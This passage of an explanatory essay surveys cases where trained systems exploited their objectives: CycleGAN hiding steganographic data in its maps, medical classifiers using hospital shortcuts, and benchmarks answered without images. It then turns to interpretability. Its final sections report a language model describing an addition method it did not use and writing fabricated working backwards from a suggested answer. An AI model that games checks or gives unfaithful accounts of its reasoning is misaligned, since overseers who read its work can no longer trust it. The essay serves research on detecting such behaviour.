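After Ofria randomised the inputs, an organism that performed a speed-enhancing task half the time still had a 50% chance of passing the test. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so one that passed by luck could hand the trait on to exact copies of itself without another test.

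Ofria had far better access to the mechanism than the investigators of Thompson's circuit or Volkswagen's engines, because he could read every command in every organism and Avida could record every mutation. Even with this access, evolved programs can be hard to follow. Chris Adami, the physicist who had earlier evolved organisms that could add numbers, told *Discover* that some of their methods were obvious and others seemed "completely insane". The explanation in Ofria's case turned out to be simple, but he did not look for it until copying rates in the main population had started to rise.

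Ofria finally fixed the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment. The system removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

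## An image-translation network that hid data in its output

CycleGAN is a system that learns to turn one kind of image into another and back again, such as an aerial photograph into a street map. In 2017 three researchers found that its maps contained a faint pattern, which it used to rebuild details of the photograph that no street map shows. Bird and Layzell could see from their evolved radio's output on an oscilloscope that it was not a real oscillator, but a person could look at CycleGAN's map and miss the pattern.

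### Two networks and two conditions

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which was designed for cases where no matching pairs of images are available. It learns from a set of photographs and a separate set of maps, without labels showing which map belongs to which photograph. One network, here called M, turns photographs into maps, and another, P, turns maps into photographs. Two other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell real images from generated ones.

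One part of the objective rewards M and P for images that the discriminators classify as real. On its own this does not make a map match its photograph, because M could answer every photograph with a convincing map of somewhere else. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a condition called cycle consistency. If someone translates a sentence from English to French and back, it should come out as it went in, and the same should hold for a photograph x and a map y:

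cycle error = average of |P(M(x)) − x| + average of |M(P(y)) − y|

The bars stand for the difference between two images, summed over all pixels. The training objective is the discriminators' part plus 10 times the cycle error.

The results looked good. In an online study, people shown a real image beside a generated one mistook the generated one for the real one in 23% of trials with maps and 27% with photographs. None of four rival methods reached 3%. Zhu and colleagues also reported, as a matter of image quality, that the rebuilt photographs were often close to the originals, even though photographs contain much more varied information than maps.

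### One map for many photographs

That closeness should have been impossible. Take two photographs, x₁ and x₂, that differ only in the colour of a roof. The correct map m is the same for both, and P can turn m into only one photograph. Whatever that photograph is,

|P(m) − x₁| + |P(m) − x₂| ≥ |x₁ − x₂|

so an honest system must get at least one roof wrong. (The other half of the cycle error causes no such trouble, since a photograph contains what P needs to pass on about the map.)

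M can get round the limit by giving the two photographs slightly different maps. The discriminator learns to recognise an obvious difference, which makes the objective worse, but a difference too faint for it to detect carries no penalty. The objective therefore selects for storage that is hard to detect, although nobody specified that the data should be hidden.

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has room for a lot of hidden data. It consists of 196,608 numbers, each on a scale of 256 levels. Each number could store one bit by being either raised one level or left alone, which gives about 24 kilobytes in total, about the size of a small JPEG photograph.

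### The dots on the roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocuous.) They then gave it a photograph from outside the training set, which showed a white roof with black dots. The roof was solid grey in the map the system produced, but the photograph it rebuilt from that map had all the dots in the right places. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of image.

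A held-out test would not have revealed the exploit, because this photograph was itself held out and the system scored very well on it. The map also looked fine. People found the exploit by comparing all three images and asking how P got the information about the dots.

To locate the information, the researchers used a standard image-processing technique that exaggerates contrast around each pixel. Areas of the generated map that had looked blank were full of fine texture, which a real map treated the same way did not have. The researchers also added random noise to the maps before P rebuilt the photographs, and averaged the damage over 50 photographs. Noise of about 3 levels in 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction nearly as much as any larger amount. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifted neighbouring pixels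 together, did little harm. P evidently relied mostly on the fine texture, and much less on the broad shapes that people read as the map.

In another experiment, the researchers edited a tree into a grass field in two different places, one at a time, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, P produced a photograph with both trees and no stray marks. The contributions of separate objects therefore add up, at least when they are small. But the change for one tree spread far beyond the tree's position, and adding it to the map of a different scene did not always produce a tree.

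People could soon say in a sentence what the system was doing, but not how it encoded the data. Chu and colleagues established how strong and how fine the pattern was, but not how a given texture represents a tree. They worked entirely from inputs and outputs, and could read the message only by running P.

### Training as an attack

Chu and colleagues explained the behaviour by comparing it with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that a network gets it wrong but people still get it right. Attackers usually make one by keeping the network's parameters fixed and using gradient descent to change the pixels, which means calculating a slope for each pixel.

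To attack P, the network that turns maps into photographs, the researchers chose a target photograph and adjusted the pixels of an unrelated map y to reduce |P(y) − target|. Almost any starting map worked. The finished map looked the same as before, but P turned it into the target photograph.

The cycle error for photographs, |P(M(x)) − x|, has the same form. Training adjusts M's parameters, whereas the attacker adjusts pixels, so training turns M into a generator of adversarial inputs for P. Training also adjusts P to reduce the same error, which makes M's task easier. As training went on, the attacks needed smaller and smaller changes to the map, as expected if P was becoming more sensitive to faint patterns.

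### Signals that people do not perceive

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a general explanation, based on work with image classifiers, of why networks respond to such faint patterns. Ordinary photographs contain signals that predict the label well but that people do not perceive. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will use any signal that helps, not just features people recognise, such as a tail or a pair of ears.

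Here, a feature is a function f that assigns a number to each image. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after the most damaging small change to each image. These signals are useful but not robust.

To show that they exist, the researchers built a training set that looks wrong to people:

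1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and altered it very slightly until a trained classifier labelled it a cat.
2. They filed it under "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
3. They did the same with the rest of the training photographs and trained a new network on the result.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, the researchers picked each new label at random. In a harsher version, they swapped labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat, so the visible content always pointed to the wrong answer. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a selection from the larger ImageNet.

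| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed swap of labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, and a network that had learned only the visible content from the swapped labels should score even lower. This network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something true about cats from pictures of dogs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such signals, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. If they are right, classifiers are hard to explain partly because of what they have learned, and better tools for reading networks will not remove that difficulty.

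### Later disputes

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, soon narrowed the result, suspecting that the alterations had let some visible features back in. A simple model restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random labels, so part of that result does come from ordinary content. The model reached only 6.8% with the fixed swap, which is worse than guessing, so the result of that harsher experiment stands.

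Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fooled one network but almost never fooled a newly trained one (0.8% of the time, compared with 52% for the usual kind). Networks trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. The original team accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful signals.

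"Do not perceive" may also be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image, and did well above chance for most images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the faint signals are entangled with meaningful ones and are easier to interpret than they look.

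Researchers also dispute whether the signals have much to do with the objects in the pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, reasoned that a real feature should be useful however a network learns. They tried four training methods, three of which use no labels, on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the faint signals. In the worst case, the networks retained 31% of the accuracy they reached with normal images, compared with 79% for images that kept only the robust features. They regard the faint signals as closer to shortcuts, which predict the right answer in the available data but have no bearing on the task.

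More recent work looks for causes inside the network. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can change many unrelated features slightly so that these side effects add up. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed that this interference is enough to create adversarial examples in small artificial networks. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. They do not think superposition is the only cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may be the main cause and could also explain the relabelling result, but they say the field has no consensus.

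The two kinds of explanation may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained a toy network on data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. When the training included adversarial examples, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced its superposition.

None of these accounts fully explains CycleGAN. They can help explain why P is sensitive to faint texture, but M adds the texture in CycleGAN's maps, which was not already a signal in the data. The texture has meaning only because P trained alongside M.

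### Removing the hidden signal

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) tried two remedies in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*. One adds random noise to the generated map during training, before P rebuilds the photograph, so that P can no longer recover a faint message. The other adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and must pick out the reconstruction. The ordinary discriminators never receive a real and a generated image of the same scene, which makes hidden patterns harder for them to detect.

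To measure how much data a system was hiding, the team replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use. This removes faint texture, and the reconstruction gets worse the more it depended on that texture. The team tested the remedies on aerial photographs and on street scenes from a video game, which the system had to turn into colour-coded diagrams of roads, cars, trees and other objects.

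| Measure | Original CycleGAN | With noise | With guess discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on hidden texture, aerial | 21.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Dependence on hidden texture, street | 27.4 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Sensitivity to added noise, aerial | 251 | 222 | 235 |
| Sensitivity to added noise, street | 447 | 94 | 213 |
| Accuracy of the map, aerial | 23.3% | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| Accuracy of the diagram, street | 22.6% | 24.0% | 23.7% |

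Both remedies reduced the hiding but did not eliminate it. With the guess discriminator, for instance, some information about road markings still got through. In most of these tests the team also gave the cycle error less weight, so the remedies may not account for all of the reduction. The exception was the noise version on aerial photographs, where dependence on the texture fell by nearly half.

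The exploit seems to have done little damage to the accuracy of the maps, which hardly rose once much of the hidden signal had gone. Dharna and colleagues' claim that the network hides a blueprint of the photograph instead of learning the intended translation therefore seems too strong for the maps. Zhu and colleagues had found, on a different set of street photographs, that training without the cycle error halved accuracy, from 22% to 11%. Requiring a low cycle error evidently still helped, even though the system could exploit the requirement.

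Reconstruction had stopped working as a check, however. In one of Bashkirova and colleagues' street scenes, the original CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, then rebuilt the car perfectly. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in a system that generated microscope images from outlines of cell nuclei, to train another network to find nuclei. One generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the system recovered the whole set of outlines from it. Training on such pairs would teach the other network to find nuclei that were not there. Filtering out the finest half of the detail before reconstruction, and training on the recovered outlines, raised the other network's score for finding real nuclei by 5.4 percentage points.

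The many-to-one argument does not explain every case. Bashkirova and colleagues also found hidden signals when the system only had to swap one animated actor for another in the same pose, a task with a one-to-one translation that needs no hidden data. Adding noise reduced the translation error on this task by about a third.

Adding noise is a simple remedy, and Zhu and colleagues could have included it from the start. They had no reason to, because their reconstructions were good and noise makes reconstructions worse. The noise also has to be of the right kind and strength. Chu and colleagues' tests imply that smooth noise would have left the message intact, and noise that is too strong would blur the map itself. Bashkirova and colleagues set the strength by looking at the rebuilt images and choosing the lowest level at which details such as road texture disappeared, a loss that someone unaware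 of the hidden signal would have taken for a fault.

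## Medical image classifiers that relied on the wrong signals

Developers usually test a medical image classifier on held-out scans. If these scans come from the same hospitals as the training scans, both sets contain the same accidental clues to the diagnosis, so a network that relies on the clues will do well on both. People could compare the map and the suspiciously good photograph that CycleGAN produced, but a classifier produces only a probability, which doesn't show whether the network relied on the clues.

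### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained networks to detect pneumonia. Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from one system than in those from the other two.

| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia |
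|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled the hospital's reports also counted a case as pneumonia when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

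The team measured the networks' performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two systems combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower when the held-out X-rays from each system were scored separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

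A small example with similar disease rates explains how a network can do better on a mixture than on either part. Hospital A supplies 100 X-rays, 34 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 260, 3 of them with pneumonia. A program that knows only the hospital gives every X-ray from A a high score and every X-ray from B a low one. There are 37 × 323 = 11,951 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one:

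- In 8,738 pairs (34 × 257), the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the program ranks them correctly.
- In 198 pairs (3 × 66), the sick patient is from B and the healthy one from A, so it ranks them wrongly.
- In the other 3,015 pairs, both patients are from the same hospital and tie.

AUC = (8,738 + 3,015 ÷ 2) ÷ 11,951 = 0.857

A program that ranks X-rays by hospital alone does not examine the lungs. When Zech and colleagues ranked their real test X-rays this way, they got an AUC of 0.861. If the program could also rank patients within each hospital as well as the real network did (0.805 and 0.733), its overall AUC would rise to 0.930, almost exactly the real network's score.

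A network that the team trained to tell hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Radiographers place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Another network identified whether X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's system stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

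To test whether pneumonia networks exploit such differences, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied how unevenly those cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, held-out test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
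| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the disease more strongly, the networks did better in the held-out test but worse in Indiana. A developer who had only the held-out results would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana.

### COVID-19 and the edges of the image

Zech's network had almost seven million parameters, and the team said the available methods for finding what drove its predictions were inexact. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied several such methods to networks for detecting COVID-19.

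Many published COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this setup using 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of that performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, where positive and negative images came from the same region, also did much worse on outside data. Neither simpler networks nor a stricter definition of a positive case closed the gap.

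The team then made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows left over from journal figures, the diaphragm and the edges of the image. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

The researchers also trained CycleGAN to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as the real disease would, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. However, CycleGAN can also make changes too faint for people to see, and the classifiers may have responded to those, which weakens the evidence.

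Editing images by hand gave more direct evidence. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. The test used only one pair of images, but the result agrees with the saliency maps. A person can understand this part of the exploit without knowing the network's parameters.

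### Race in medical scans

Other signals are much harder to identify. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98.

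The researchers tried to find out how the networks did it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, made little difference. The researchers also filtered out the broad shapes until the team's radiologists could not tell that the image was an X-ray, and the networks still performed well. In most cases one ninth of the image was enough. The signal seemed to be nearly everywhere, and the team could not isolate it. Like the faint patterns in ordinary photographs, it was useful to a network although people did not perceive it.

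These networks were trained to predict race, so doing so was not an exploit. The experiment shows that information about race is available to a diagnostic network, but does not by itself show that any such network uses it. Gichoya and colleagues say they established no new differences in performance between racial groups, but they suspect their finding is connected to differences found in earlier studies, such as X-ray classifiers that more often wrongly labelled Black patients as healthy. To demonstrate an exploit, researchers would have to vary the link between race and disease in the training data, as Zech's team did with hospitals.

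The result may not hold for every type of scan. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports much weaker predictions of race. These predictions carried over poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

### Networks with equal scores

In Zech's experiment the shortcut raised the held-out score, so training favoured it. A shortcut can also survive by scoring the same as an honest solution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. Two such networks, f and g, may still behave differently in use:

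score of f on P ≈ score of g on P, but score of f on Q ≠ score of g on Q

Here P is the source of the training and test data, and Q is the place where people will use the network. A held-out test estimates only the scores on P. Adding more examples from P makes the estimate more precise, but the developer still cannot tell from it which network they have.

The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random starting values of some parameters. Their scores varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for every familiar camera, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

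The contrast was larger with ordinary photographs. Fifty networks trained identically except for random choices averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

If a shortcut raises the score, as recognising the hospital did for pneumonia classifiers, developers who repeat the training will probably get the same flaw again. If the shortcut scores no better than the right signal, they may get a different network each time, so carefully inspecting one reveals little about the next. In that case, D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers can often require the right behaviour without losing accuracy on the standard test, whereas removing a shortcut that raises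 the score will lower it.

### Larger models, same hospitals

Many newer medical systems are adapted from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of data. In pathology, where the images show stained tissue under a microscope, such models still pick up a great deal about the hospital a sample came from. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, and could predict the hospital from a model's internal numbers more accurately than they could predict the type of cancer. When classifiers built on the models made mistakes, they tended to confuse a sample with other kinds of tissue from the same hospital, so in this case the hospital signal did affect the diagnosis.

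A larger comparison, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), found that none of the 20 models it tested was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises the comparison, notes that models trained on more data tended to be more robust, although correcting for stain colour and hospital did not remove the drop in performance between hospitals. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a more successful correction to one model, which cut the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

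### Answers without the image

Some models can pass a test of reading medical images without receiving any images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They often described the missing images in confident detail.

The researchers then trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat all the leading models that had access to the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The training and test questions evidently shared wording patterns that revealed many of the answers.

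Answering some medical image questions from the text alone is legitimate, because a doctor also learns a lot from a patient's history. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, while guessing would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its accuracy without images fell to 20%. It had apparently learned which answers tend to appear together, or had memorised published questions. An older model, GPT-4o, scored only 3% without images because it usually declined to answer, which would be the right response in a clinic.

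People can identify some of the clues once they look for them. In many questions, the correct option is the longest or most specific. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 306 such questions to remove this difference, and the models' accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The paper also assembled 1,000 questions on which models that saw only the text scored 5.2%. That is well below chance, so the selection probably also removed questions that the models had guessed correctly.

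To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark makers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing than when they left the image out without saying so, so the usual check underestimates the problem. They do not claim that models never use images. In Gu's test, GPT-5 scored much higher with the images than without them, which shows that it did use them.

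### Outside tests and better data

Testing at other hospitals would catch many of these shortcuts. Such testing exposed the problems in Zech's and DeGrave's networks and, like the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, did not require anyone to understand the mechanism. Careful data collection also helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative COVID-19 X-rays. They appeared in a collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three that medical professionals curated.

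Adding more data has mixed effects. Zech and colleagues pooled data from two hospital systems with different disease rates, which gave their network a shortcut and inflated its held-out score. Yet the pooled network also had the highest AUC on the outside test in Indiana, 0.815 compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the two networks each trained on one system. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so these differences could be due to chance. The two single-system networks showed no significant drop there, which may mean that they worked equally well or that the test was too small to reveal a problem.

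A more basic limitation is that outside tests reveal a shortcut only if it stops working at the new hospital. DeGrave's team found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken in images from outside hospitals. If either is related to the disease in both places, a network can rely on it and still pass the outside test.

Chest drains can be a misleading signal in X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to let the air out, so a visible tube often means that someone has already made the diagnosis. One earlier network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in patients with drains and 0.770 in those without. Zech and colleagues warn that because this treatment is common everywhere, a network that detects drains might do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department.

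To catch this, testers have to score patients with and without drains separately, so somebody must first suspect the drains and label them. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, did this for a more recent model and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. They still saw signs of the shortcut in how the model's confidence changed from layer to layer. But the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from another network, and when the researchers examined five X-rays by eye, three labelled as having no drain contained one.

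## Taking a small trained network apart

Researchers found most of the medical classifiers' shortcuts by changing the images or the hospital and seeing how the scores changed. A more direct method is to work out from a network's parameters which steps it performs. Researchers have done this almost completely for a small network that adds two numbers, and partly for some behaviours of large language models. The small network gives the right answers, so it is not an exploit, but it shows how much work it can take to understand a procedure that was learned in training rather than written by a person.

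### One line of code and 225,000 parameters

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock face with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. A sum that goes past 112 wraps round to 0, so 70 + 60 makes 130, which wraps round to 17. In many programming languages, a programmer can write the whole calculation as

(a + b) % 113

where % means "take the remainder". Anyone who knows the symbol can see what the line does and why it works for every input.

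In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do the same job. The network turns each of the two input numbers into a list of 128 numbers, combines the lists, passes the result through 512 units, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its output is the answer with the highest score. The network has roughly 225,000 parameters, although there are only 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained it on 30% of the sums, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

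### Adding by turning

The network adds numbers by placing them on circles and adding their angles. At frequency k, the number n sits at k × n ÷ 113 of a full turn. The network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, it does the following:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of A and B, the angles of the two inputs.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of A + B, using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
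3. For every possible answer, with angle C, it works out cos(A + B − C). This equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for all the others.

It then adds up the results of the third step over the five frequencies.

Take 70 + 60 at frequency 14. Since 14 × 70 = 980, which is 8 full turns of 113 with 76 left over, A is 76/113 of a turn, or 242.1°. In the same way, B is 49/113 of a turn, or 156.1°. The second step gives

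cos(A + B) = (−0.47 × −0.91) − (−0.88 × 0.41) = 0.79

sin(A + B) = (−0.88 × −0.91) + (−0.47 × 0.41) = 0.62

These correspond to an angle of 38.2°, the position of 17 at this frequency, so the answer 17 scores 1. But 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, almost a full turn. One frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones, so the network needs several.

| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
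|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

With equal weight on all five frequencies, no wrong answer scores higher than 33 does. The real network weights them somewhat unequally and only approximates the multiplications, but the gap is wide enough that the errors don't change which answer scores highest.

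### Checking the explanation

The first clue was that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. Nanda and colleagues then tested their explanation by altering the network:

- They replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The network's error rose by 3% and its accuracy did not change.
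- They removed each of the five frequencies in turn from the final scores. The error rose considerably every time.
- They removed everything except the five frequencies. The error, already tiny, fell by 70%, so what they had left out of the explanation was slightly harmful noise.
- They blocked the ten signals (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the units affect the answer. The network then did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

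This is much stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of a few graphs. The researchers say it took a lot of manual work. The problem was also unusually well suited to this kind of analysis. They knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute and could run it on every possible input. Unlike the investigators of Thompson's circuit, they could read and change every number inside the network. Modular addition also has a well-understood mathematical structure, so once they saw waves, they knew which formulas to look for.

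The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes through the data, but its answers to the other sums stayed poor until about pass 9,400. In between, it was gradually building the circular method, but the error on both sets hardly moved, so a developer watching the scores would have thought that nothing was happening. Understanding the mechanism let Nanda and colleagues detect this progress, because removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the network's performance on the training sums.

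### Other networks, other methods

This explanation does not necessarily apply to other networks that add. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method described above "the Clock" and reports that networks of similar design often learn a different one, "the Pizza", sometimes running several imperfect copies of it in parallel. Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention (the part that combines the two inputs) can abruptly switch it from one method to the other. A held-out test could not distinguish a good Clock from a good Pizza, because both give the right answers.

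*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of the same idea. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, such as 9, 17 and 25 in the example, and only one number is a candidate at every frequency. This resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to identify a number from its remainders after several divisions. If this is right, whether two networks do the same thing depends on how detailed the description is.

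Seeing the structure can also depend on choosing the right mathematics. Earlier researchers looked for waves in a network trained to multiply modulo a prime number, and reported that it used every frequency with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses such a network by writing each number as a power of a fixed base, which turns multiplication into addition of the exponents.

Even careful explanations have needed correction. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a family of problems that includes modular addition. One team published an explanation in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues conclude that such an explanation is the best available account, and that others may fit the same evidence.

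### Tracing one answer through a language model

Nobody can run a language model on every possible input, and there is no formula for what it should compute. Anthropic's researchers therefore study a simplified stand-in for one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method, called circuit tracing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. It works like this:

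1. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original's internal activity with 30 million "features". Only a few are active at a time, and many match a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. For one prompt, they map how the active features affect each other and the output, and discard the weak connections.
3. They sort features with related meanings into groups by hand.
4. They suppress or swap these groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the map predicts.

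For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the answer at around 92. Another worked only on the last digits, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens.

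Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add through parameter adjustments that improved its predictions. Nothing forced the explanation to match the method, so the explanation was not evidence of how the model added, even though the model had no reason to conceal anything.

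In another example, closer to an exploit, the researchers gave the model a problem whose last step was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model could not calculate this cosine, but the researchers told it that someone had already worked out the final answer as 4. Its written working gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The map indicated that it had divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would produce the suggested answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the working changed to match. This matters for coding agents because developers often monitor them by reading their written reasoning.

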